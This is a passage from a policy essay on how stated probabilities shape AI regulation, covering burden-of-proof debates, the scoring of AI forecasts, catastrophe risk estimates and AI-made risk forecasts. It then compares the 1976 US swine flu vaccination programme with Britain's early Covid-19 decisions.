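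Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is biased. Researchers find it easier to study harms they can measure in a laboratory than harms to society, and nobody can have data on a disaster without precedent. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes made it easier for engineers to neglect safety warnings. Industry also does and funds much of the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organisations with the most papers at the 2023 meeting of NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference.

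They also say that industries have used demands for more evidence to delay regulation of tobacco, acid rain, ozone-destroying chemicals and fossil fuels. They illustrate this with three unattributed quotations and invite readers to guess the sources. One comes from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence. Another is from a 1990 paper in which the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming too uncertain to justify drastic action. The third is from a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing SB 1047. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who later broke with the company, called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

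The resemblance is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that the people asking for evidence about AI are wrong. Casper and colleagues chose cases in which the danger was real, and honest scientists have surely said similar things about dangers that turned out not to be real. The tobacco comparison is also imperfect, because doctors in 1965 already had large studies of lung cancer deaths among smokers, while nobody has comparable data on an AI catastrophe. Casper and colleagues make a more specific point about interests. They report that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors, including a vice-president of Meta and founders of several AI firms, had ties to companies that the article did not disclose. The article later gained a general note saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations.

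Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. They concede that poor evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, such as registering models and reporting incidents, because these rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine, and Britain and the United States one each.

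They are too quick to call the downside of registering models "practically negligible". They note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to carry out the most burdensome measures, so a small rival would have more new work to do than the incumbents. A size threshold, like the one in SB 53, reduces this problem. Since Narayanan and Kapoor support reporting rules too, the serious disagreement is about restrictions on building or releasing models.

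Bommasani's later paper, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), considers how anyone would know that the evidence was good enough. It observes that NeurIPS received more than 25,000 submissions that year, while even basic information, such as what people use AI models for, remained very scarce. Bommasani proposes that the conference organise a process for finding out what AI researchers agree on, modelled on the UN's climate panel. Whoever ran it would gain influence, because opponents of a rule could cite the lack of a consensus. He acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on industry money and thinks that rules on conflicts of interest can manage the problem. He also praises the climate panel for using standard phrases tied to numerical likelihoods where its authors cannot agree. If AI researchers copied that practice, their demand for evidence would lead them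 to publish probabilities.

### Who gains from each default

If companies may act until someone proves harm, developers gain the most influence, because they profit while regulators wait for proof and hold much of the evidence their critics need. Users and small developers also gain, because they can adopt or build on new models without asking permission. People who would suffer from a rare disaster lose influence, because they usually can't prove the risk before the disaster happens.

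If companies must first prove that their products are safe, officials gain influence, because nobody can prove perfect safety and someone has to decide how much evidence is enough. John Hathcock of the Council for Responsible Nutrition, an American trade association, objected that proving safety was an impossible burden for new food products (Hathcock (2000), in *The Precautionary Principle*). Large firms can better afford the tests, and firms whose products are already on the market may face fewer new competitors. Campaigners gain if they can decide which dangers count as serious. The public is better protected from bad products but may wait longer for good ones and never learn which ones it missed.

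Stating a probability would make the burden of proof more definite, though someone would still have to supply and defend the estimate. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, gives the example of a regulator who can say only that the risk of a catastrophe is between 1% and 10%. For the downloadable model, that range would rule out a permanent ban, which would require a risk above 20%, and would favour a year's wait at almost every value. The developer would have to argue that the risk is close to 1% or that a year of testing would reveal nothing, and advocates of a ban would have to explain why the risk is more than twice the regulator's upper limit. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can justify even so wide a range, the legislature can still say how large a risk it would accept, so that developers and their critics know what each has to show.

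## Can forecasts about AI be checked?

A regulator who puts a risk between 1% and 10% gives everyone something definite to dispute, but the figure restrains the regulator only if someone can later show that it was wrong. Defenders of AI forecasting say that scoring holds forecasters accountable in a way that is impossible with lobbyists or columnists. Critics answer that the most important forecasts cannot be scored. Several years of forecasts about AI's abilities have now been tested, but forecasts of catastrophe have not.

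### Calibration and scoring rules

Harford (2026) writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in the 1980s Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. This made him wonder what the word "expert" could mean. One way to find out is to collect many numerical forecasts and compare them with what happens.

Forecasters are calibrated if events happen as often as they predict, so that about 70% of the events they rate at 70% occur. If it rains on 30% of days, a person who says "30%" every morning is calibrated, but their forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones. Scoring rules reward both calibration and the ability to make such distinctions. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better,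 and a 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The best possible score is 0, and a forecaster who calls an event impossible scores minus infinity if it happens.

Under both rules, people expect their best score when they state what they believe. Someone who believes 70% expects a Brier score of 0.21 if they say so, and a worse 0.25 if they exaggerate to 90%. Over many forecasts, a campaigner who inflates a danger and a company that plays it down would both score worse. But the rules can only score forecasts that give a number and a date. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, gave neither when he warned of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm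 Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

### How milestone forecasts have fared

The 2022 tournament that included questions about extinction also had questions about the near future, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. Four of the answers concern AI: scores on three standard tests, and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given these outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts in the field 24.6%. For the gold medal, the two groups gave probabilities of 2.3% and 8.6%. The gold-medal forecasts have Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, which look almost equally bad, but their logarithmic scores of −3.8 and −2.5 separate the two groups much better. The four surprises probably share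 one cause, unexpectedly fast progress in AI generally, so they are weaker evidence against the superforecasters than four unrelated failures would be.

The experts may have been more accurate on AI partly because they were enthusiastic about their own field. Climate specialists in the same tournament expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

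Forecasts made since then have mostly been too cautious as well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own as a member of the institute's expert panel. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, Todd expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists' forecasts. It scored 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had $100 billion by July.

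Hardly anyone foresaw how fast AI would advance in mathematics. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a $1 million reward each. Todd put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem. The expert panel seems to have done better. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported a median 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. If OpenAI's solution counts as a success, that forecast has a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but it gave little indication that the result was less than a year away. To test forecasters' judgement about speed, organisers have to ask about several dates.

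Company leaders' forecasts do worse under stricter grading. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), on the unsigned website AI Forecast Ledger, counts one success among five settled predictions. Amodei, Musk and Altman made three of the four that failed. The site grades only the most prominent predictions and fails any that misses its date. Todd's rule of thumb is to read an executive's "six months" as six to 18 months. Governments planning a rule would find Todd's approach more useful, since an event that happens a year later than predicted can still catch them unprepared.

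The forecasting record therefore strengthens company leaders' position. Their success is limited to forecasts of AI abilities and revenue, and it probably comes from their private knowledge of unreleased models and spending plans. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. Correctly predicting what a model can do is little evidence that someone can predict how much harm it will cause or what a law would cost its maker.

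Superforecasters lose some standing because they have not beaten specialists at forecasting AI since 2022. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor advised anyone who trusted the tournament's extinction figures to prefer the superforecasters' figures, because trained forecasters usually beat specialists.

Individual forecasters of both kinds also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. But Todd says many of his own forecasts fell short because he expected the faster trend of 2024 to fade, and it didn't. A committee clerk can extend a trend line from public data, and a lobbyist who disputes it then has to explain why the trend will break. When a government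 leaves milestone forecasts out of AI policy, the public loses this check, which takes little effort.

### The spread of catastrophe estimates

Newer estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are as far apart as the old ones. In May and June 2026, the institute asked its expert panel about a catastrophe that would kill more than a tenth of humanity. In September, it published AI models' answers to a similar question in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). According to the paper, Dario Amodei has put the chance of human extinction at 25%.

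| Who | Outcome caused by AI | By | Median or stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | A tenth of humanity dies | 2050 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | A tenth of humanity dies | 2100 | 5% |
| AI models, 2026 | A tenth of humanity dies | 2050 | 6% |
| AI models, 2026 | A tenth of humanity dies | 2100 | 12.3% |
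| Dario Amodei, 2025 | Human extinction | Next few decades | 25% |

Other figures use different definitions. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk to have at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. According to *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, a post announcing the study, more than $100 billion in financial losses was enough to count as a catastrophe. These estimates may therefore not conflict with the panel's much lower 2%, but a journalist who quotes both figures without their definitions will suggest that they do.

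Some of the disagreement about AI risk concerns how fast AI will improve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the expert panel gave a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2050 if progress up to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. A government that accepted these figures would have reason to revise its view of the danger as AI reached milestones.

How much the gap between the forecasts matters depends on the policy. Suppose a measure removes a fifth of the extinction risk and legislators value each life at $10 million, which puts the loss of eight billion people at $80 quadrillion. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 0.005% a year and the AI experts' 3% is about 0.04%. A rule costing $10 billion a year breaks even at an annual risk of roughly 0.00006%, so it is worthwhile on either group's forecast. A drastic restriction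 costing $5 trillion a year breaks even at about 0.03%, so it is worthwhile only on the experts' forecast.

### How many forecasts would it take?

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, to show that a good record cannot settle which estimate to trust. Both know the true probability of every event, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that G says 1% when the true probability is lower. G is therefore wrong on only about one question in a hundred, and by less than one percentage point.

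The average gap between their scores is tiny. If ε is G's floor of 0.01, the gap is proportional to ε² under the logarithmic score and ε³ under the Brier score. Luck also affects the scores, and its effect on an average over *N* questions shrinks only with the square root of *N*. Detecting a gap of size *d* therefore takes a number of questions proportional to 1/*d*². That gives about 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million forecasts, for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶, or a trillion, for the Brier score. These rough estimates omit constant factors. With the constants included, a 95% chance that F comes out ahead takes about two billion forecasts under the logarithmic score and two trillion under the Brier score.

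The result assumes that F and G answer different questions, so one of them may get an easier set by chance. Tournament organisers normally give everyone the same questions. F and G then give identical answers 99 times in 100, so luck on those questions doesn't affect the comparison, and about 100,000 questions are enough under either score. If the organisers ask only about events whose true probability is below 1%, about 1,000 are enough.

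Gross exaggeration shows up even sooner. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, either the forecasts were too high or something with a 5% chance has occurred. An organiser could collect 300 such questions in a year, so Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in calling this kind of error undetectable. Smaller risks do require many more events, and the same test of a 0.01% forecast takes 30,000.

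Their remaining argument is that skill at one kind of forecast may not carry over to another. AI disasters would also be related to one another, since one bad design could cause many. The only direct evidence comes from the 2022 tournament, where the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the questions resolved so far and their views on long-term risks.

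Narayanan and Kapoor also think that scoring pushes estimates up, because forecasters lose so many points under the logarithmic score for rating a real danger near zero. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% does best by reporting the average, about 5%. But expected loss rises in proportion to probability, so the average is also the right figure for a break-even calculation. Their doubt about reciprocal scoring is harder to answer. In this method, organisers reward people for predicting one another's forecasts instead of waiting for the event. The method gave good results on the effects of Covid policies, but with little evidence about extinction, people can earn the reward by staying close to the last published median.

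Forecasters can make part of the question checkable by asking about smaller harms. The panel's experts gave a one-in-four chance that by 2031 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. They also expected Americans to report $25 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way of choosing such questions, in which experts map out the near-term events most informative about the long-term risk. People on both sides can then say in advance what would change their minds.

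### Forecasts made by AI models

On ordinary questions, AI systems now forecast about as well as skilled people. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that in July 2026 they became statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test. A year earlier, he had written that they could not compete. In September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Ten professional forecasters still finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots that summer, but Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found the margin far too small to be significant.

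AI forecasting could spread influence more widely. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. A small campaign group that could not afford such a team may soon be able to check a developer's claims about next year's models with an ordinary AI subscription.

The institute's September dashboard uses the same tools to forecast AI catastrophe, with four leading AI models chosen by their scores on an index of general ability. Each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short explanation, according to the project's page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The institute repeats this every week and publishes the median. On 10 September, the forecast chance of an AI catastrophe was 0.01% within a year and 0.47% by the end of 2030. For 2050, individual models' forecasts ranged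 from 1.5% to 7.5%.

The models' skill at ordinary questions is weak support for these figures. Alexander describes the main open problem as learning how that skill declines on other kinds of question. He begins with conditional questions, which a legislature needs answered to know how much a law would reduce the risk. The institute has published preliminary conditional forecasts, but observers will see what happens either with the law or without it, never both. The models can also read published human estimates, so their agreement with human experts is not independent confirmation.

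All four models on the dashboard at launch came from OpenAI or Anthropic. There is no evidence that either company has adjusted its models' answers about AI risk. But if officials came to rely on the dashboard, two of the firms they regulate would be training the models that produce its forecasts.

### Separating belief from ignorance

A single probability can hide how little its author knows. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), an issue brief for the Georgetown research centre CSET, illustrates this with a six-sided die of which an observer has seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. One face certainly has a star, so the strength of the evidence for rolling a star, which Lohn calls belief, is 1/6. Two faces certainly lack one, so at most four could have a star, and the plausibility of rolling one is 4/6. The observer might still estimate the probability as 1/3 from the faces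 seen. Belief and plausibility differ because of the three unseen faces.

Lohn proposes that experts on AI risk report three numbers that add up to one: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), their certainty that it won't (*N*) and their ignorance (*I*). The plausibility of catastrophe is *C* + *I*, and its probability is *C*/(*C* + *N*). An expert who reports [0.25, 0.75, 0] claims to know everything relevant and gives a probability of 25%. An expert who reports [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] admits to knowing almost nothing and also gives 25%. The first expert considers catastrophe mostly implausible, at 0.25, while the second rates its plausibility at 0.997.

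Lohn applies this to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a study of 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group estimated a 25% chance of catastrophe and the sceptics 0.1%. Lohn shows that both groups could hold the same belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, if the sceptics were half ignorant and the concerned group almost wholly ignorant. They would then be disagreeing about the case against catastrophe. This is only a possibility, because nobody asked the participants. Lohn infers from their written reasons that their beliefs probably did differ.

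Converting to a single probability also involves a choice. Lohn's formula leaves out *I*, which amounts to assuming that the unknown part resembles the known part. If the second expert split the 0.996 evenly between catastrophe and safety, the probability would be about 50% instead of 25%.

The three numbers would make the dispute over the burden of proof explicit for legislators. Under [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], almost any break-even probability falls between the belief and the plausibility. A legislature that demands evidence first would act only if the belief exceeded the break-even probability, while a precautionary one would act if the plausibility exceeded it. Lohn expects that high plausibility numbers may lead to more aggressive policy, so safety campaigners would have reason to quote the plausibility and developers to quote the belief.

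Analysts would also gain some influence, because the method they choose for combining experts' answers can change the result. If two experts report [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0], one standard method gives a plausibility of 4.2%. Another treats their disagreement as ignorance and gives 32%. Lohn admits that such differences are an important shortcoming, and that experts would still be putting numbers on the unknowable. The triplets are also harder to score than probabilities, because an expert who answers [0, 0, 1] can never be wrong. Lohn would have policymakers keep asking for a probability as well, and later events can test only that part of the answer.

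## Pandemic decisions with and without stated probabilities

Health officials who face a new virus may have to act within weeks despite ignorance of this kind. In 1976 American officials set out to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu without telling the President how likely an epidemic was. British ministers had plenty of figures as Covid-19 spread in early 2020 but still acted late. Both governments later commissioned long investigations, so outsiders know an unusual amount about who influenced the decisions.

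### An outbreak in one army camp

In January 1976, recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with flu, and one died. Most of the sick had that winter's ordinary strain, but the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found a swine flu virus in the dead man and a few others. Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) explain in *The Swine Flu Affair* that experts believed a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. Almost nobody under 50 had antibodies to the swine flu virus. Blood tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught it, evidently from one another. But by March, searches elsewhere in the country and abroad had found no other case of spread between people.

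The virologist Edwin Kilbourne had already written in the New York Times, on the basis of three dates, that pandemics came every eleven years and that the next was due in 1979. Walter Dowdle, who ran the CDC's laboratory in 1976, later pointed out that the gaps between recognised pandemics since 1890 were 28, 39 and 11 years, which is no pattern (Dowdle (2006), in *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*). Kilbourne's forecast gave a date but no probability, and it made the Fort Dix virus look like the pandemic that experts were expecting.

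### A "strong possibility"

On 10 March the CDC's outside advisers on vaccines agreed that a pandemic was possible and that manufacturers should start making a vaccine. Three days later David Sencer, the CDC's director, finished a memorandum for the health secretary, David Mathews. Sencer wrote of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu in the coming winter and described the choice as "go or no go". He set out four options and recommended that the government buy vaccine for all 213 million Americans and that public clinics and private doctors inject it within three months, at a cost of $134 million.

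Manufacturers faced a real deadline. They grew flu vaccine in fertilised eggs and had just finished the next season's supply. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) reports that if they slaughtered the roosters, as they usually did at that point, they could not start again for months. But the deadline applied only to making the vaccine, and the government could have waited until summer to decide whether to inject it. Sencer combined manufacture, planning, vaccination and monitoring into one decision and gave his superiors about two weeks to make it. In an interview published as *Swine flu of 1976* (Bulletin of the World Health Organization, 2009), Fineberg called this the fundamental strategic flaw.

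Sencer gained the most from the lack of a stated probability. Without one, his superiors could not ask whether the risk was high enough to justify mass vaccination but too low to justify rushing it. Budget officials suspected that the CDC was exaggerating, but they knew too little about the virus to say so and questioned the cost estimates instead. One participant in the White House discussions called the memorandum "a gun to our head", because if it leaked, a President who had rejected it would look as though he had gambled with lives to save money.

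When Mathews asked how likely an epidemic was, James Dickson, a senior health official, answered "Unknown". Dickson recalled that he could tell from Mathews's face that the decision was already made. Mathews reasoned that "unknown" meant more than zero, and that no politician could tell voters after an epidemic that the odds had seemed too low to act on. The same day he wrote to the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976", twice the deaths of 1918. Five days earlier, an epidemic had been considered only a possibility.

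Theodore Cooper, the government's senior health official under Mathews, also refused to give President Gerald Ford a probability, although he once offered "one to 99". In *Reflections*, the closing chapter of their study, Neustadt and Fineberg report that Sencer and Cooper were proud of having refused. Doctors of their generation thought it unprofessional to put a number on a judgement that no laboratory had tested, and worse to do so in front of laymen, who might mistake it for a measurement. That fear was reasonable, but the phrase they used instead misled Mathews at least as badly as a number might have.

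### What the experts privately thought

Most of the advisers who met on 10 March later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%. Kilbourne had thought it very likely. Nobody stated a figure at the meeting. Some may have had a similar range in mind for the chance that a pandemic, if it came, would be severe. If so, their estimates imply that the chance of a severe pandemic was between 0.04% (2% of 2%) and 4% (20% of 20%). The advisers gave their estimates after they knew that no pandemic had come, so they may have remembered being more doubtful than they were.

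Better evidence comes from a paper that three Boston researchers were writing at the time. In April and May 1976 they used anonymous Delphi questionnaires to collect estimates from 15 scientists and epidemiologists. Some had taken part in the government's decision and disliked quantifying their judgement, even as a favour to a colleague. The group put the probability of further swine flu outbreaks at 10%. If the virus spread, they expected a pandemic like the milder ones of 1957 and 1968.

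A 10% chance of an epidemic may still have justified continuing the $135 million programme. Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) estimated that an epidemic could cost more than $6 billion if the government did nothing. If the programme prevented all of that loss, it would break even at a probability of about 2.3%, or 4.5% if it prevented half. Most of the range of the advisers' private estimates is above both figures.

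The paper's own analysis was less favourable to Sencer's plan. At a probability of 10% and a cost of about a dollar a person, offering the vaccine to everyone did not give the greatest net benefit. A programme for adults aged 25 and over was worthwhile only if more than 59% of them accepted the vaccine. In August a Gallup poll found that 53% of Americans intended to be vaccinated. According to *From jurisdiction to veridiction*, a history of the economics of American vaccination policy, earlier studies had mostly justified programmes that officials had already chosen, and the paper departed from them by examining the conditions under which this one would be worthwhile. But it appeared on 30 September, the day before vaccinations began.

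### The adviser who wanted to wait

Russell Alexander, a professor of public health at the University of Washington, wanted the government to make the vaccine and then wait. He thought doctors should be cautious about injecting anything into 200 million people. Harold Schmeck, a New York Times reporter who attended the March meeting, remembered him asking at what point in the progress of the disease and the preparations the government would switch from vaccinating to stockpiling. Nobody answered, and Sencer, who chaired the meeting, did not press the committee to discuss it. His staff had already dismissed stockpiling because the vaccine took two weeks to work and air travel could carry the virus across the country before clinics caught up.

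Alexander lost influence partly because his position depended on the probability of a pandemic, which the committee would not discuss. Someone who thought the risk was 2% and falling had a strong case for waiting, but in a meeting that had agreed only that a pandemic was "possible", Alexander seemed merely hesitant. He was also a mild man, and other members barely remembered his objection.

On 24 March Ford consulted a group of scientists that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed rival polio vaccines. Alexander was not there, because the White House aide who drew up the list had not heard of him and the health officials did not suggest him. Ford asked for a show of hands in favour, then for objections, and then offered to wait in the Oval Office for anyone who preferred to speak privately. Nobody came, although one of the scientists later regretted not having told Ford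 to hold off until the threat was real. Ford announced the programme that afternoon, with Salk and Sabin beside him.

By June there had still been no second outbreak, and Sabin had changed his mind and publicly backed stockpiling. In July Ford asked Cooper whether any of their assumptions about the disease had changed. Cooper said no. A pandemic was still possible, and its probability was still unknown. Most specialists thought the odds were dropping every week, but, as Neustadt and Fineberg observe, "there can be no fall-off from 'unknown.'" Fineberg made the same point in 2009 when he noted that "possible" can describe an event with one chance in ten or one in a million. Ford had no stated assumption to revisit, so he pressed Congress to keep the programme going.

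Officials could have lowered a stated probability as the months passed without another outbreak. Suppose they had said in March that the chance of a pandemic was 10%, and that if one was coming, there was a 70% chance of finding another outbreak by July. After a quiet spring, the probability would have dropped to 0.03/(0.03 + 0.90), or about 3%. That is below the break-even figure for a vaccine that prevents half the loss, though the government had by then committed much of the money, which made continuing cheaper than starting. The 70% is invented, and Sencer would have disputed it. He and Donald Millar, who managed the programme at the CDC, point out that in 1918 flu broke out at an army camp in April and did not spread widely until late summer. If the chance of an early warning was only 30%, a quiet spring would have lowered the probability only to about 7%. Sencer and Alexander could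 then have argued about how much a quiet summer should lower the probability, which was their real disagreement.

### Manufacturers, insurers and the end of the programme

Vaccine manufacturers and their insurers also gained. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers against lawsuits because nobody could estimate what millions of claims would cost, and the manufacturers then refused to bottle the vaccine. Ford had already promised it to every American, which left the government little room to bargain. Congress resisted until early August, when a mysterious illness killed people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. Officials feared it was swine flu until the CDC ruled that out on 5 August, but within a week Congress had passed a law directing any claims to the federal government. The insurers collected $8.5 million in premiums for the small risk that remained.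 Congress thus acted on a vivid but irrelevant event, as people do in Sunstein's account of precaution.

Vaccinations began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people in ten weeks. Then doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a sometimes fatal paralysis, among vaccinated people. The risk was about 1 in 105,000, and the risk of dying was 1 in 2 million. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December because they could not put the risk on a consent form until they had measured it. The government had both started the programme in March and stopped it in December without knowing the probability of the harm it was trying to prevent. No pandemic came. The next health secretary replaced Sencer within weeks of taking office, so the influence he had gained did not last.

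### The defence

Sencer and Millar still thought in 2006 that it was "better to err on the side of overreaction than underreaction". The programme cost $137 million, which they put at less than $500 million in 2006 money, while a pandemic might have cost far more. They feared that if officials waited for proof that the virus was spreading, it would spread faster than people could be vaccinated. They also say that the CDC deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic and that a member of the secretary's staff raised it with the White House. This seems inconsistent with Sencer's memorandum, which mentioned the 450,000 American deaths of 1918–19 among its opening facts.

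Sencer and Millar's argument about cost is a better justification for buying the vaccine than for injecting it. A stockpile would have insured the country against a pandemic without exposing healthy people to side effects, provided clinics could have vaccinated people quickly. Nobody knows whether they could. CDC staff thought most vaccination programmes would take two to three months and that the virus could be widespread in less than two months, but one sceptical state health commissioner claimed his state could have done it in six weeks. Sencer and Millar concede that the decision to start vaccinating on the evidence from Fort Dix alone deserves "serious question and debate", and that Ford's personal sponsorship made the programme harder to change or stop.

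### Two remedies

*Reflections* contains two remedies. The first is to break a decision into its parts and argue about each in probabilities. If one expert says 2% and another says 20%, they have to explain the difference. An official can then see whether they disagree about how far the virus will spread, how severe it will be or how well the vaccine will work. Neustadt and Fineberg thought this was probably the better method but doubted that public health officials would agree to it.

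Their second remedy is to ask Alexander's question in public before the decision: what evidence, and by when, would make the government change course, and to what? Sencer could have made mass vaccination depend on a second outbreak of a stated size, the kind of trigger robust planners use, without anyone having to give a probability. Alexander's doubt would then have affected policy in July even if he was absent, because a quiet summer would have postponed the injections without anyone having to argue for the delay again.

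Experts can evade this question as easily as they evade numbers. In January 1978 the new health secretary gave a panel of flu experts a list of specific questions, but nobody made the panel answer them one by one. Neustadt and Fineberg explain that medical committees prefer to agree on a general conclusion, since members can support vaccination while expecting different epidemics. The official who must decide therefore has to insist on the details. A government could use the same method for AI, without settling the probability of catastrophe, by requiring a bill's sponsors and opponents to say which test results or incidents would change their minds.

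### Britain in early 2020

The British government planned for emergencies around a "reasonable worst case", the worst outcome that planners consider plausible enough to prepare for. The figures in it are not a forecast. At the end of February 2020, the minutes of the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), the government's main panel of science advisers, included a reasonable worst case with no stated probability, in which 80% of the population caught Covid-19 and 1% of those infected died. In a country of 67 million, that is more than 500,000 deaths.

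On 16 March Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London published a model with a similar result. The group projected that about 510,000 people in Great Britain would die if nobody changed their behaviour, and about 250,000 if the government isolated the sick and protected the old but let the virus spread. In the second case, patients would need several times as many intensive care beds as hospitals had. The same day Boris Johnson, the prime minister, asked people to avoid unnecessary contact, and a week later he ordered a lockdown.

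The timing has led many people to credit or blame the modellers. They did influence which options looked acceptable, because ministers could no longer treat letting the virus spread slowly as a moderate course. But officials in Downing Street had started to rethink the strategy the weekend before, once they understood how soon hospitals would fill up. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, concluded in December 2020 that ministers had at first relied on SAGE to fill a gap in strategy that they should have filled themselves. On this view, the scientists had influence because the politicians had not said what they were trying to achieve. A joint report by two House of Commons committees in 2021 found little evidence that ministers had sufficiently challenged the assumptions behind the advice. Outside scientists could not challenge them either, because SAGE's minutes were secret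 until the end of May 2020.

The worst case did not make ministers act quickly. They had the 80% figure more than three weeks before the lockdown. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's 2025 report on political decision-making called February 2020 a lost month. It cited modelling that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July, roughly half the deaths of the first wave. That estimate also comes from a model, and it depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved without an order. Ministers may find it easy to set aside a worst case with no probability, because they can accept that 500,000 deaths are conceivable and still think them unlikely.

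Some of the numbers were wrong in ways that encouraged delay. In mid-March SAGE thought cases might be doubling every five or six days, but by 23 March it estimated that the number of intensive care patients was doubling every three or four. Over a fortnight, an epidemic grows about sixfold if it doubles every five and a half days, and sixteenfold if it doubles every three and a half. The advisers corrected the estimate within days because hospital admissions showed it was wrong, whereas Ford's "unknown" lasted from March until the programme ended.

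Later in the year ministers used figures selectively. In September 2020 SAGE recommended considering a short lockdown, and Johnson chose milder measures. When he announced a second national lockdown on 31 October, his advisers showed a chart with a projection of up to 4,000 deaths a day, from a model that its makers had already updated. The UK Statistics Authority, the official watchdog, criticised the government for not publishing the data and assumptions behind such figures. Johnson had not felt bound by the numbers in September, but in October he used them to help justify the lockdown.

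The people who wrote the worst-case scenarios years earlier also had influence. The government's 2017 risk register allowed for up to 750,000 deaths from pandemic flu but only up to 100 from a new infectious disease. The figure of 100 helped determine what the country prepared for, and before 2020 hardly anyone outside government had reason to dispute it. The Inquiry's first report, in 2024, found that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, and recommended that governments assess a wider range of scenarios instead of relying on single worst cases.

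### How much two cases can show

In 1976 other authorities facing the same virus mostly decided to wait. The World Health Organization recommended a "wait and see" policy, and *WHO Knows Best* (Dehner, 2010) finds that limits on what its member states could produce drove that decision. British opinion also favoured caution, according to Dowdle. If these authorities did not state probabilities either, leaving them out does not by itself lead to overreaction. The omission helped Sencer because the United States had vaccine factories, a deadline and a President who did not want to be blamed for deaths.

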